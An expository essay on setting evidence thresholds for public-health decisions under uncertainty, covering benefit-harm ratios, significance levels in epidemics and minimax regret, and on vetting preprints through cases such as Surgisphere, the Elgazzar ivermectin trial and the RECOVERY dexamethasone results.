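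The 67% figure comes from the trial's design. The researchers had hoped to improve survival by 10 to 30 percentage points and saw an improvement of 29. Djulbegovic and Hozo inferred that the researchers would have been content with 10, and so could accept losing two-thirds of the benefit. But a researcher who would be happy with a smaller benefit may still be very unhappy about giving patients a toxic treatment that doesn't help them at all. The 10% and 30% rows are more useful because they show how much tolerance the decision requires.

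Very low tolerance rules out almost any action. If r is zero, the decision-maker needs complete certainty. For a typical pooled analysis of small, inconclusive trials, the ordinary rule requires B to be at least 1.44 times H, while someone who will risk only 1% of the benefit needs B to be at least 59 times H.

Regret can also move a threshold for poor reasons. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale report that it raised the threshold for treating suspected tuberculosis from 2.7% to between 20% and 60%. They also cite a study of doctors monitoring small aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Although one patient's death gave them almost no information about the next patient, doctors who had lost a patient while waiting operated sooner on the next one, even where guidelines advised against it.

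Some regret reflects real harm. If a health agency withdraws a vaccine over a false alarm, parents may distrust its next announcement. Adding that harm to H, where others can question its size, is better than demanding more certainty without explaining why.

### From a study to a probability

Using the formula requires the probability that a claim is true, which a study does not report. The cancer trial had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that such a large difference would be very rare if the two treatments were equally good. The p-value is not the probability that they are equally good, which also depends on how plausible the claim was before the trial.

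Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed how to combine the two. Suppose researchers test 200 treatments, half of which work, in trials that detect 80% of the treatments that work and give a false positive for 5% of those that don't. They will get 80 true positives and 5 false ones, so a positive result has a 94% chance of being true. If selective reporting or other bias turns a tenth of the negative results into positive ones, there will be 82 true positives and about 15 false ones, and the chance falls to 85%. Ioannidis gives that figure for a good randomised trial of a treatment that had a 50% chance of working.

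The starting probability matters a lot. In exploratory studies of possible causes of disease, perhaps one suspected link is real for every ten that are not. Ioannidis estimated that even a large study's positive finding then has about a one in five chance of being true.

A 20% chance that such a finding is true is enough to justify acting if B is more than four times H. A finding that is probably false can therefore justify a warning label, though it would rarely justify a ban.

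### Significance levels in an epidemic

Drug regulators usually ask whether a trial's result is statistically significant, rather than calculating the probability that the drug works. This standard limits the chance that a trial of a useless drug gives a positive result, usually to 5%, or to 2.5% if the test looks only for benefit. *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) quotes international guidance that also accepts a 10% to 20% chance of missing a drug that works. These limits stay the same whether the disease is mild or is killing thousands of people a week.

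Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks*, calculated which significance level would do the least total harm during Covid-19. They simulated an epidemic in a population of 300 million and made these main assumptions:

- Each infected person infects two others on average at the start (this number is called R0), and 0.1% of the population is already infected.
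- The death rate rises from 0.3% of infected people under 50 to 14.8% of those over 80.
- A new treatment has a 23% chance of working and a new vaccine 40%, in line with past success rates.
- The trial enrols 100 patients a week in each group, needs a week to see whether the product has worked, and has at most a 90% chance of detecting one that works.
- A death is as bad as 100 infections.
- Approving a useless product does harm because people think they are protected and stop taking precautions.

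A slower trial lets more people become infected before an effective product arrives, but a faster one is more likely to get a useless product approved. The table shows the level that best balances these two risks under several versions of the model.

| Version of the model | Treatment | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| R0 stays at 2 | 7.1% | 13.6% |
| R0 falls from 3 to 1.5 as governments restrict contact | 14.4% | 26.4% |
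| R0 stays at 4 | 17.3% | 28.1% |
| R0 stays at 2, and a death is as bad as 10 infections | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| R0 stays at 2, and 0.01% are infected at the start | 1.2% | 2.3% |

Their test is for benefit only, so 2.5% is the fairer comparison. The best level for a treatment in the first row is nearly three times that.

The level for vaccines is higher because, in the model, they start with a higher chance of working before the trial. Combining each starting probability with the trial result, as Ioannidis did, gives the two products similar chances of working. In the first row, a treatment that passes its trial has about a 79% chance of working, and a vaccine about 82%. In the second row, the chances are about 65% and 69%.

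The model by Chaudhuri and colleagues counts only the loss of precautions as the harm from falsely approving a vaccine, although they acknowledge that a dangerous immune reaction would make a false approval much worse. They still conclude that vaccines should be evaluated even faster than treatments. This does not follow, because a vaccine goes to millions of healthy people, and a rare side effect could outweigh the advantage of the vaccine's better starting odds.

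The results also depend heavily on the inputs. When Chaudhuri and colleagues varied five of their assumptions about the trial, the drug and the disease, the best significance level for a treatment ranged from 0.1% to 85.3%. Half of the combinations gave a level between 2.7% and 19.9%. A regulator could not use the paper's 7.1% as a rule, but the paper makes a good case that a single significance level cannot suit every epidemic.

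The best levels can also be stricter than 2.5%, as in the last row of the table, because an epidemic that starts smaller leaves time for a larger trial. The best trial of a treatment then has 399 patients in each group instead of 242.

### The value of waiting

The basic formula assumes a single, final choice between acting and not acting, but officials can often wait for more evidence or act while they collect it. During Covid-19, according to *Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*, drug regulators could approve a drug, reject it, allow it only in research, or authorise it for emergency use while trials continued. Delay could harm many patients, as 3,000 to 5,500 people a day were entering hospital in the US alone.

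Pauker and Kassirer analyzed a simpler version in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), in which a doctor can order a test before deciding. The test is useful only between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because the test is too risky or even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because a negative result would not change the decision or the test is not worth the risk and delay.

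An invented example shows how to account for losses from delay. A product has a 10% chance of being hazardous. Officials lose 50 units by never acting if it is hazardous, and 2 units by restricting it permanently if it is safe. With only these two options, the threshold for restricting it is 2/52, or about 4%, so at 10% they should restrict it.

Now suppose a perfect test will give the answer in five days. Each day without a restriction loses 3 if the hazard is real, and each day of temporary restriction loses 0.1 if it is not. The expected losses are:

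- Never act: 10% × 50 = 5
- Restrict permanently: 90% × 2 = 1.8
- Wait for the test without restricting: 10% × 5 × 3 = 1.5
- Restrict until the test result: 90% × 5 × 0.1 = 0.45

Restricting only until the test result arrives is clearly the best option. The loss is a quarter of that from a permanent restriction, even though officials take the same action on the first day. The length of the test doesn't affect whether a temporary restriction is better than waiting, because both losses grow in proportion to the number of days. The temporary restriction is better than waiting whenever the probability of a real hazard is above 0.1/3.1, or about 3%.

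Both the quality of the test and the ease of lifting the restriction affect the result. Suppose the test misses 20% of real hazards and wrongly flags 10% of harmless products. The officials follow the test, and a hazard they miss eventually does its full damage of 50. Or suppose the test is perfect but the officials can never lift a restriction.

| Option | Perfect test, restriction easy to lift | Unreliable test | Restriction impossible to lift |
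|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Restrict permanently | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wait for the test | 1.5 | 2.38 | 1.5 |
| Restrict until the test result | 0.45 | 1.59 | 1.8 |

With the unreliable test, restricting until the result arrives is only slightly better than restricting permanently. If the test missed more than about 24% of real hazards, the officials would do better to ignore it and keep the restriction.

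However, the officials may be able to use the same test differently. Many tests give a score rather than a yes or no, and Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Treating a test's accuracy as fixed makes the test look less useful than it is. In the invented example, missing a hazard is far worse than keeping a needless restriction, so the officials should choose a cautious cut-off. If the new cut-off misses 5% of hazards but flags 30% of harmless products, the expected loss falls from 1.59 to about 1.1.

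If the officials can never lift a restriction, waiting is the best option, but only because the test is quick. Each day of waiting adds 0.3 to the expected loss, so if the test took more than six days, imposing a permanent restriction immediately would be better. Most restrictions fall somewhere between easy and impossible to lift. In this example, the temporary restriction remains better than waiting unless the chance that it will become permanent is more than 78%. An official who argues against a temporary measure because such measures tend to last should therefore say how often they do.

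### Stakes without a price

The numbers in these examples were easy to choose because they were invented. In real decisions, some of the stakes have no obvious numerical value. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a healthy woman with a mutation in the BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. She may consider having both breasts removed as a precaution, but the psychological and social harms of the surgery are hard to quantify.

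The formula needs only a ratio, though, and doctors already compare such stakes without putting a value on each. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

A decision-maker can also start with the probability and calculate the break-even ratio of B to H. If a hazard has a 10% chance of being real, the restriction is worthwhile when B is more than nine times H. Officials may agree that the ratio is above nine even if they cannot say whether it is 30 or 300. If plausible ratios run from 20 to 200, the probability needed to justify the restriction lies between about 0.5% and 5%, so a 10% chance is enough across the whole range.

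This stops working when the range includes the break-even value. If some officials think the ratio is 3 and others 30, the threshold could be 25% or 3%, and a 10% chance meets only the lower one. Officials can then use the calculation to identify what they disagree about, but they still have to decide whose values should count.

### Unknown probabilities

The probability may be even harder to estimate than the stakes. A new hazard has no track record, so one expert may say 1% and another 30%, and neither may be able to show that the other is wrong. Manski and Tetenov accept that calculating with probabilities is compelling when the decision-maker has credible ones, but they suspect that people often have none they can defend. They point out that statisticians have long struggled to explain where the starting probabilities should come from.

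An alternative rule, minimax regret, doesn't use probabilities. An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The decision-maker finds each option's largest possible regret and chooses the option for which it is smallest. In the hazard example with a perfect test, the largest regret is 50 for never acting, 15 for waiting, 2 for a permanent restriction and 0.5 for restricting until the test result. By this rule, the last option is again the best, whatever the probability of the hazard.

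The rule has a serious weakness when the only choice is whether to act. It then favours acting whenever B is larger than H, as the ordinary formula would if the claim had a 50% chance of being true. Someone who uses the rule to avoid inventing a probability therefore acts as if they had chosen 50%, which is much worse than a rough guess when the hazard is far-fetched.

Minimax regret is more useful when there are trial data. Manski and Tetenov examined the rule of giving future patients whichever of two treatments did better in a trial, however small the difference. In many such trials, this rule comes close to minimising the largest regret. By their formula, 74 patients in each group are enough to keep the loss, averaged over possible trial results, below five deaths per 100 patients. A conventional trial designed to detect a difference of that size could need about 2,100 in each group if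 roughly half the patients die.

The numbers differ so much because the two methods have different aims. A conventional test limits how often researchers wrongly declare a treatment better. Manski and Tetenov multiply the chance of choosing the worse treatment by how much worse it is. Choices based on a small trial are often wrong when the two treatments are nearly equal, but then the mistake does little harm. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (2020) applied this approach to early Covid-19 trials and found that choosing the treatment that did better in the trial came much closer to the best possible results than relying on significance tests.

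This is a good reason not to dismiss a small trial just because its result falls short of significance. But the method works only if the measured outcome includes everything that matters. A trial with 74 patients in each group will usually miss a side effect that kills one in 1,000, and it cannot show whether the drug is worth its price. If a company tests 20 useless drugs in small trials, about half will do better than standard care by chance. Patients who take those drugs may do no worse on the measured outcome, but they will be exposed to any side effects the trials were too small to detect.

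### Catastrophic outcomes

Very large losses can dominate the calculation. In the hazard example, if the loss from never acting were 1 million instead of 50, the threshold would fall from about 4% to one in 500,000. At 10 million, it would be one in 5 million. Evidence can rarely distinguish between probabilities that small, so the decision would depend almost entirely on how large a disaster someone imagined.

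Break-even values help a little by showing how likely a disaster must be for a restriction to be worthwhile. If the threshold is one in 500,000, an official can ask what evidence would put the chance above or below it. If there is none, the calculation has not justified the restriction. Minimax regret makes matters worse, since it favours whichever option avoids the largest imaginable loss, however unlikely. It also gives no clear answer if the restriction could itself lead to a disaster, for example by delaying a drug that would have stopped an epidemic.

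The calculation should still include disasters. A regulator that handles hundreds of small hazards can rely on averages because its gains and losses will roughly balance over time. But better results elsewhere cannot make up for an irreversible catastrophe, so it is reasonable to spend more than the expected loss to prevent one.

A sensible compromise is to require some specific reason to take the disaster seriously, such as a known mechanism, a similar event in the past or a worrying test result. Officials can then look for a cheap temporary measure while they investigate. This works well if a good test will be available soon, but for some possible disasters nobody knows how to design one.

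### Who bears the costs

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In the figures Chaudhuri and colleagues used, Covid-19 was about 49 times as deadly for infected people over 80 as for those under 50. Suppose a drug prevents the same share of deaths and causes side effects equally often at every age. If B equals H for the younger group, the threshold is 50% for them but only 2% for the over-80s. A single threshold for everyone would either deny the drug to older people who should have it or give it to younger people who should not.

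Officials can solve this by calculating a threshold for each group and recommending the drug only to groups for which it is worthwhile. They cannot do this when a measure affects everyone at once, as when they close a factory to protect its neighbours. Closure may be worthwhile overall even though the workers lose their jobs and receive none of the benefit. Compensating the workers can make the result fairer, and officials should include the cost in their calculation.

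Patients and governments can also disagree about the same treatment because they pay different parts of its cost. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale report that the generally accepted limit on spending in the US is between $50,000 and $200,000 for each additional year of healthy life. A patient whose insurer pays has little reason to count that money, while an insurer or health ministry has to consider what else the money could buy. Each may apply the formula correctly and reach a different threshold, so whoever publishes a threshold should state whose gains and losses it includes.

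## Checking a preprint before relying on it

The probability in a threshold calculation often comes from a preprint, because there may be nothing better in the first months of an emergency. Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues found in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (2024) that journal versions of Covid-19 drug trials appeared a median of 121 days after the preprints. An official who cannot wait that long needs to know whether to believe the preprint and how much it is likely to change before publication.

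### How much preprints change

Several teams have compared preprints with the journal articles that followed. *Robustness of evidence reported in preprints during peer review* (Nelson, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looked at estimates of how deadly, common and infectious Covid-19 was. Davidson and colleagues looked at randomised trials of Covid-19 drugs. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) also included other kinds of study, as well as measures such as lockdowns.

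Other studies covered a wider range of preprints. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared abstracts on Covid-19 with abstracts on other subjects. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* (Janda, Khetpal and colleagues, 2022) covered many kinds of clinical studies, sampled from medRxiv, the main preprint server for medicine. *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* (Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues, 2023) followed studies of disease prevention, and *An evaluation of the preprints produced at the beginning* (Sterian, Samra and colleagues, 2024) followed preprints from the 2022 mpox outbreak.

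| Study | Preprints compared with a journal version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | 100 on Covid-19, with over 1,000 estimates | Estimates changed by 6% on average; the correlation between versions was 0.99 |
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 66 on preventing or treating Covid-19 | Results or the abstract's conclusion in 55% |
| Brierley and colleagues | 184, about half on Covid-19 | A main conclusion, to a major degree, in 17.2% of Covid-19 abstracts and 7.2% of others |
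| Davidson and colleagues | 109 randomised trials of Covid-19 drugs | The estimated effect, slightly, in 9 trials; the overall conclusion in none |
| Janda and colleagues | 547 clinical studies | Main numerical results in 18.9%; the interpretation in 3.8% |
| Sommer and colleagues | 161 on prevention, out of 329 posted | The main effect, to a major degree, in 4.4%; the meaning of the conclusion in 3.1% |
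| Sterian and colleagues | 60 on mpox, out of 76 posted | Some numerical result in 53%; a main conclusion reversed in 5% |

The figures range from almost no change to changes in more than half of the papers, largely because the teams counted different things. Sterian and colleagues counted any change in a numerical result, including one laboratory measurement that moved from 92.68% to 93.5%. The main conclusions stayed the same in 22 of the 32 papers with changed numbers. Oikonomidi and colleagues also counted small numerical changes, along with changes in how confident the authors sounded. When a conclusion changed, the authors most often kept a positive finding but added a note of uncertainty.

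Some preprints report a trial that is still running. In one small Chinese trial, the first version covered 44 patients, and 24% of those who took the antiviral lopinavir/ritonavir had side effects. Three weeks later the authors posted results for 86 patients, and the figure was 35%. They had not told readers that the first results were preliminary. Oikonomidi and colleagues included cases like this, while Davidson and colleagues left out 13 trials whose preprints gave interim results, which helps explain why the results they studied seem to change so little. An official has to judge a new preprint before knowing whether its results will change, so it is worth asking the authors whether they have finished collecting data.

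The type of study matters too. Trial organisers normally decide in advance what to measure and how to analyse it, but people who run surveys or build models have more choices to revisit. All three reversed conclusions on mpox came from observational studies. In one, a survey of how people would respond to the outbreak, the preprint reported that 69% intended to have fewer sexual partners and 78% intended to have less sex. The journal version reported 31% and 22%. Each figure is 100 minus the original, which suggests that the researchers had mixed up the answers.

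Janda and colleagues also compared the journal article with the latest version of the preprint, whereas most of the other studies used the first version. Their count therefore left out any mistakes that authors had already corrected by updating the preprint.

The 6% average and 0.99 correlation are less reassuring than they seem. Nelson and colleagues put tiny death rates and very large case counts on the same scale, a range so wide that an estimate could double without changing the correlation much. The average also covers only estimates that appear in both versions. Authors deleted 11% of the preprint estimates before publication, and these may have included some of the worst.

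Still, reversals were rare in every sample. Brierley and colleagues found one contradiction in 184 papers, and Davidson and colleagues found no trial whose conclusion changed. If a journal publishes a preprint, the numbers will probably change a little and the finding will probably survive. But if a drug is worth its side effects only when it cuts deaths by at least 15%, a small revision could change the decision when the preprint reports a 16% cut, though not when it reports 40%.

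### What the comparisons leave out

A preprint that never reaches a journal can't be compared with a published version. Of the 329 prevention preprints, journals published 161 within a year, and seven of these had a major change in the main effect. Nobody knows how many of the other 168 would have changed that much, so the share of all 329 with a major problem could be anywhere from about 2%, if all 168 were sound, to 53%, if none were.

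With longer follow-up, more preprints have been published in journals, but some remain unpublished. Janda and colleagues found that journals had published 77% of 1,399 preprints within two years.

Evidence is mixed on whether preprints that remain unpublished are weaker. One study of Covid-19 trials found that preprints with a low risk of bias were three times as likely to reach a journal as those with a high risk, according to The Medical Republic's *Most covid preprints were published, but use caution*. AJMC's *Most COVID-19 RCT Abstracts Posted to medRxiv Published After 1 Year* reports another study, which found that the abstracts of unpublished trials were less complete and presented their results more favourably. But Nelson and colleagues found no link between experts' quality scores for 67 preprints and whether those preprints were later published.

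Journals also reject papers for reasons that have little to do with whether they are right. When Sommer and colleagues asked 152 authors why their preprints remained unpublished, only 12 answered. Seven mentioned rejection, and the reasons journals had given included lack of novelty and too few figures. A preprint that is still unpublished after a year deserves some extra suspicion, but one posted last week doesn't, because it hasn't had time to be published.

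These studies also do not measure the effect of peer review. Brierley and colleagues point out that some authors post a preprint only after a journal's referees have commented on it, and that others revise in response to colleagues or new data.

The larger limitation is that two versions of a paper can agree and both be wrong. Sterian and colleagues rated the quality of 25 mpox papers before and after publication, and most were poor both times. Referees sometimes persuaded authors to describe their methods better, but could not make them recruit a more representative group of patients. The two versions might also match perfectly if someone had invented the data.

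### The Surgisphere affair

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, malaria drugs that many hospitals were giving to Covid-19 patients. The US drug regulator had authorised their emergency use. The study reported an analysis of records from 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, supplied by a small American company, Surgisphere. It reported that about 9% of patients who took neither drug died, compared with between 16% and 24% of those who took one of them, with or without an antibiotic. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the reported death rate for patients on hydroxychloroquine alone was still about a third higher than for those who took neither drug.

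This paper was peer-reviewed, and officials acted on it quickly. On 25 May the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that it had stopped assigning new patients to hydroxychloroquine in Solidarity, its international trial of Covid-19 treatments, while a safety committee reviewed the data. Two days later France withdrew permission for hospitals to use the drug against Covid-19 outside trials.

By 28 May more than 100 researchers had signed an open letter to the authors and the journal. They complained that the authors had not named the hospitals, released any data or obtained an ethics review. They also found the numbers hard to believe:

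- The study had more deaths in Australia by 21 April than the whole country had recorded: 73 in five hospitals, against a national total of 67.
- For the African figures to be right, hospitals with sophisticated electronic records linked to Surgisphere would have had to treat about a quarter of the continent's known cases and see 40% of its deaths.
- Patients on different continents were implausibly similar in their other illnesses and habits.

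James Watson, the statistician who organised the letter, worked on a hydroxychloroquine trial and so had an interest in the outcome. His interest mattered little because anyone could compare the Australian figure with the public death count.

Surgisphere replied that it had put one Asian hospital in the wrong group, but it stood by the results. It refused to give independent auditors the full data, citing its agreements with hospitals. Three of the paper's four authors retracted it on 4 June, 13 days after it appeared. The fourth author was Surgisphere's founder. On the same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper that used the company's data.

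WHO had already restarted the hydroxychloroquine arm on 3 June, after its safety committee reviewed the deaths and found no reason to change the trial. It closed the arm for good two weeks later, because by then randomised evidence showed that the drug did not help hospital patients.

WHO's pause was a reasonable response to what it knew on 25 May. If the paper was right, every extra patient assigned to the drug was in danger, and a short pause was easy to reverse. But WHO also had randomised data of its own, and the organisers of the British RECOVERY trial used theirs differently. Within days of the paper, their independent monitoring committee compared deaths among the trial's patients and advised the organisers to keep recruiting. On 5 June they announced that 25.7% of patients on hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 23.5% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.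 RECOVERY had many more patients on the drug than WHO did, so its committee could be more confident. A long pause in both trials would have left doctors unsure about the drug for longer.

Referees missed the problems because they usually assume that the data exist. That September *The Lancet* changed its rules to require more than one author to have seen and verified the underlying data.

### The Elgazzar ivermectin trial

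Bad preprints can do more damage when they are included in evidence reviews. In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar, of Benha University in Egypt, and his colleagues posted a preprint on a trial of ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms. They reported that two of 200 Covid-19 patients on ivermectin had died, against 24 of 200 in the comparison groups. That would be a 92% reduction in deaths, a far larger effect than any proven Covid-19 drug had at the time.

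The preprint had been up for eight months when Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, noticed that parts of its text seemed to be copied from elsewhere. The trial data were online in a locked file, and he guessed the password, 1234. According to the file, some patients had died before the trial started. Nick Brown, a researcher who specialises in finding errors in data, counted at least 79 records that looked like copies of others. The preprint reported four deaths among patients with mild or moderate illness who did not take ivermectin, but the file had none. The server, Research Square, withdrew the preprint in July 2021.

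By then two peer-reviewed meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, had included the trial. One found that ivermectin reduced deaths by 62%, the other by 56%. An invented example shows how one trial can have so much influence. Suppose all the other trials together had 20 deaths among 500 patients on the drug and 24 among 500 without it. That is a 17% reduction, which could easily be chance. Simply adding the Elgazzar figures gives 22 deaths among 700 patients on the drug and 48 among 700 without it, a 54% reduction.

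Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool, who had led one of the meta-analyses, went back and checked the trials' quality and, where he could, their raw data. His team found that the apparent effect on survival depended on trials with a high risk of bias or signs of possible fraud. Removing one paper was therefore not always enough, because other doubtful trials supported the same conclusion.

A systematic review is normally the last step in making a finding more trustworthy, but here two reviews gave credibility to a trial whose data the reviewers had not examined. Lawrence, Brown and three colleagues later recommended that reviewers ask for anonymised individual patient records and treat a trial with suspicion if its investigators will not share them. This would slow reviews and exclude some honestly conducted trials, because privacy law or a sponsor can prevent sharing. The delay is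 worthwhile when a single trial dominates the result.

### The MIT paper on AI and materials discovery

Economics has a much longer tradition of circulating papers before peer review, and its readers are used to relying on them. In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper on how AI affects scientific research. He said that a large American company had given 1,018 of its scientists, in random order, an AI tool for designing new materials. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company made 17% more product prototypes. The most able scientists gained the most, and 82% of the scientists said they were less satisfied with their work.

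The paper seemed to answer a widely debated question with a better design than most studies of AI at work. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Nature* covered it. Two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it in the press, and other researchers cited it. The student submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked, and why he had never heard of a laboratory that had gained so much from such a tool. They could not resolve his doubts and took them to the university. On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and the journal. It said the author was no longer at the university.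 MIT did not publish its review's findings, citing student privacy, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong with the paper.

The most useful check would have been to find out whether anyone besides the student had seen the data or spoken to the company. Checking the study's design or size would not have helped, since both looked excellent. Confidential partners are common in economics, but a partner's name can be kept from the public and still given to an adviser or editor. Someone who found the company's number independently and called it might have settled the matter in a day.

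A specialist could also have questioned whether the paper's account was plausible. Few companies employ more than 1,000 materials scientists in one laboratory, and the rollout of the AI tool supposedly began in 2022, when such tools were still new even to researchers. The economists who admired the paper were experts on labour markets and did not raise these doubts, but someone who knew about materials did. Officials who want a quick opinion on a preprint should therefore consult at least one person who has done the kind of work it describes.

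### A check that takes hours

One person with some statistical training can do most of the following in an afternoon, although authors may take longer to reply.

| Check | Question to ask | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Has anyone other than the supplier of the data examined the raw records? | The co-authors have seen only summaries |
| Registration | Did the researchers register their plan before they started? | They registered late or changed the main outcome |
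| Design | Could the groups have differed even if the treatment did nothing? | Doctors chose who received it |
| Size | How many deaths or other events does the result depend on? | A few more events would change the conclusion |
| Plausibility | Do the dates, totals and percentages fit each other and outside records? | A hospital group reports more deaths than its country |
| Conflicts of interest | Who gains if people believe the result? | The data supplier is also an author |
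| Independent replication | Has another team found the same thing with different data? | All the supporting papers use one database |
| Dependence | Would the decision be different without this paper? | It would, and the other checks have raised doubts |

The checker should first make sure they have the latest version. Gehanno, Grosjean and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*, examined 182 preprints cited in four leading medical journals. For 51 of them, a journal had already published the final version when the citing article appeared, and 21 of those final versions differed from the preprint in their data or conclusions. In one study of patients in New York, the odds ratio linking age over 75 to hospital admission fell from 66.8 in the preprint to 37.9 in the final version. The checker can't rely on the server to flag a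 newer version, since medRxiv had no link to the journal article for 43% of the published preprints. Titles often change, so searching for the authors' names works better than searching for the title.

Registration, design and size are the easiest to check, but those checks depend on the authors' account of what they did. They can show that an honestly reported study is weak, but will usually miss dishonest reporting that makes a study look strong. Only the checks on data access, plausibility and replication test whether the account is true.

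Few authors make their data public. Among 556 studies of Covid-19 measures and treatments, Oikonomidi and colleagues found that data were public for 19% and offered on request for 33%. Rejecting every paper without open data would therefore exclude most of the literature. When privacy prevents publication, the authors can let an independent statistician inspect the records. If that is also refused, as in the Surgisphere case, there is good reason to stop relying on the paper until someone has verified it.

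Late registration is also common among trials that turn out to be sound. In the sample of 109 Covid-19 trials, 25 were registered after they began. Late registration matters most when researchers could have picked the outcome behind the headline result after seeing the data. It matters less when the outcome is death, which any researcher would have counted anyway.

Checking a trial's design includes checking what the comparison group received. Elgazzar's comparison patients took hydroxychloroquine, so even if the data had been genuine, the trial could not have shown how ivermectin compared with ordinary care alone. When judging whether a trial is large enough, the number of events is a better guide than the number of people. A trial with 10,000 healthy volunteers and six deaths provides very little information about what prevents death.

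Plausibility checks need no special access. A reader can recalculate the percentages from the raw counts, compare the totals with official statistics for the same place and dates, and consider whether the researchers could have recruited so many people in the time reported. An effect several times larger than that of any similar treatment deserves extra scrutiny. If there is a data file, sorting it by age, date and test result will often put duplicate records next to each other.

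Preprints can omit conflicts of interest. Seven of the 60 published mpox studies listed conflicts missing from their preprints, and six of these involved drug or biotechnology companies. A disclosed conflict matters less when outsiders can repeat the work. One of Janda's co-authors helped found medRxiv, the server whose preprints they assessed. He declared this, and anyone who doubts the comparison can redo it with the same public papers.

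Replication counts only if the data are separate. The *Lancet* paper, the one in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a preprint in favour of ivermectin all used Surgisphere's database. A fault in that database affected all three, so counting them as three separate studies would have overstated the evidence.

Warning signs like these lower the probability that a paper's claim is true, and officials then have to ask whether the lower probability changes their decision. Suppose they put the chance that a product is dangerous at 40% if they trust a preprint and 5% if they ignore it. If their threshold for a warning label is 2%, they should add the label either way, without waiting for the authors to reply. If their threshold for a ban is 60%, they should not ban the product even if they trust the preprint. But if their threshold for suspending sales is 20%, the decision depends on whether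 they trust the preprint, and they should try to speak to whoever holds the raw data before they make it.

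## Acting on results that have not been published

A preprint at least gives outsiders a full paper to check. Officials sometimes have to act on less, such as a press release, a regulator's confidential file or their own agency's unfinished analysis. During the pandemic, British and American officials did so in decisions about a drug, a vaccine schedule and mask advice.

### The dexamethasone announcement

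In early 2020 most official guidance advised against routinely giving steroids to Covid-19 patients. *Clinical Evidence Informing Treatment Guidelines on Repurposed Drugs for Hospitalized Patients* (Wüstner, Hogger and colleagues, 2022) traces how that guidance changed. WHO and the German specialist societies advised against steroids in March, and a US panel did so in April for most hospital patients. They had almost no data on Covid-19, so they relied on studies of influenza and of SARS and MERS, which are caused by related viruses. Penn Medicine, a group of American hospitals, did the same. Reviews had linked steroids to more deaths from influenza and slower clearance of the SARS and MERS viruses, according to *The Penn Medicine COVID-19 Therapeutics Committee* (Anesi, Degnan and colleagues, 2023).

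Reviewers using GRADE would mark this evidence down for indirectness. Doctors also disagreed about whether to give steroids. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) report that as many as half of Covid-19 patients in some hospitals received them. The guidance was therefore weakly supported, so officials needed less evidence to overturn it.

The RECOVERY trial supplied that evidence. Between 19 March and 8 June 2020, it assigned 2,104 hospital patients to a low dose of dexamethasone for up to ten days and 4,321 to usual care alone. The University of Oxford announced the results on 16 June in a press release, *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020). It described the design and reported that the drug cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen. Patients who needed neither did not benefit.

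England's chief medical officer sent an alert to doctors the same day. MHRA's *CMO Messaging*, a notice from the UK medicines regulator, asked them to consider dexamethasone for hospital patients who needed oxygen or ventilation, the patients who seemed to benefit, and said that treatment outside hospital was not appropriate.

Outsiders could check very little that day. Mahase pointed out in *Covid-19*, a *BMJ* news report, that there was no preprint. The researchers gave rate ratios, which compare the death rate on the drug with the rate without it, but not the number of deaths. The death counts appeared six days later in the preprint, and the journal paper followed on 17 July.

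| | Announcement, 16 June | Preprint, 22 June | Journal paper, 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with complete follow-up | Over 94% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Deaths on dexamethasone | Not given | 454 of 2,104 (21.6%) | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) |
| Deaths on usual care | Not given | 1,065 of 4,321 (24.6%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) |
| Rate ratio, all patients | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Rate ratio, on a ventilator | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
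| Rate ratio, oxygen only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Rate ratio, neither | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.19 |

The finding barely changed between the preprint and the July paper, although 73 more deaths became known in that time. The final report, *Dexamethasone in hospitalized patients with covid-19*, has the same totals as the July paper.

Dividing 21.6% by 24.6% gives 0.88, not 0.83. By chance, the patients on dexamethasone were 1.1 years older on average, and the researchers adjusted for age. Their first analysis plan did not include this adjustment, which would normally be suspicious. But they also published the unadjusted results, which led to the same conclusions.

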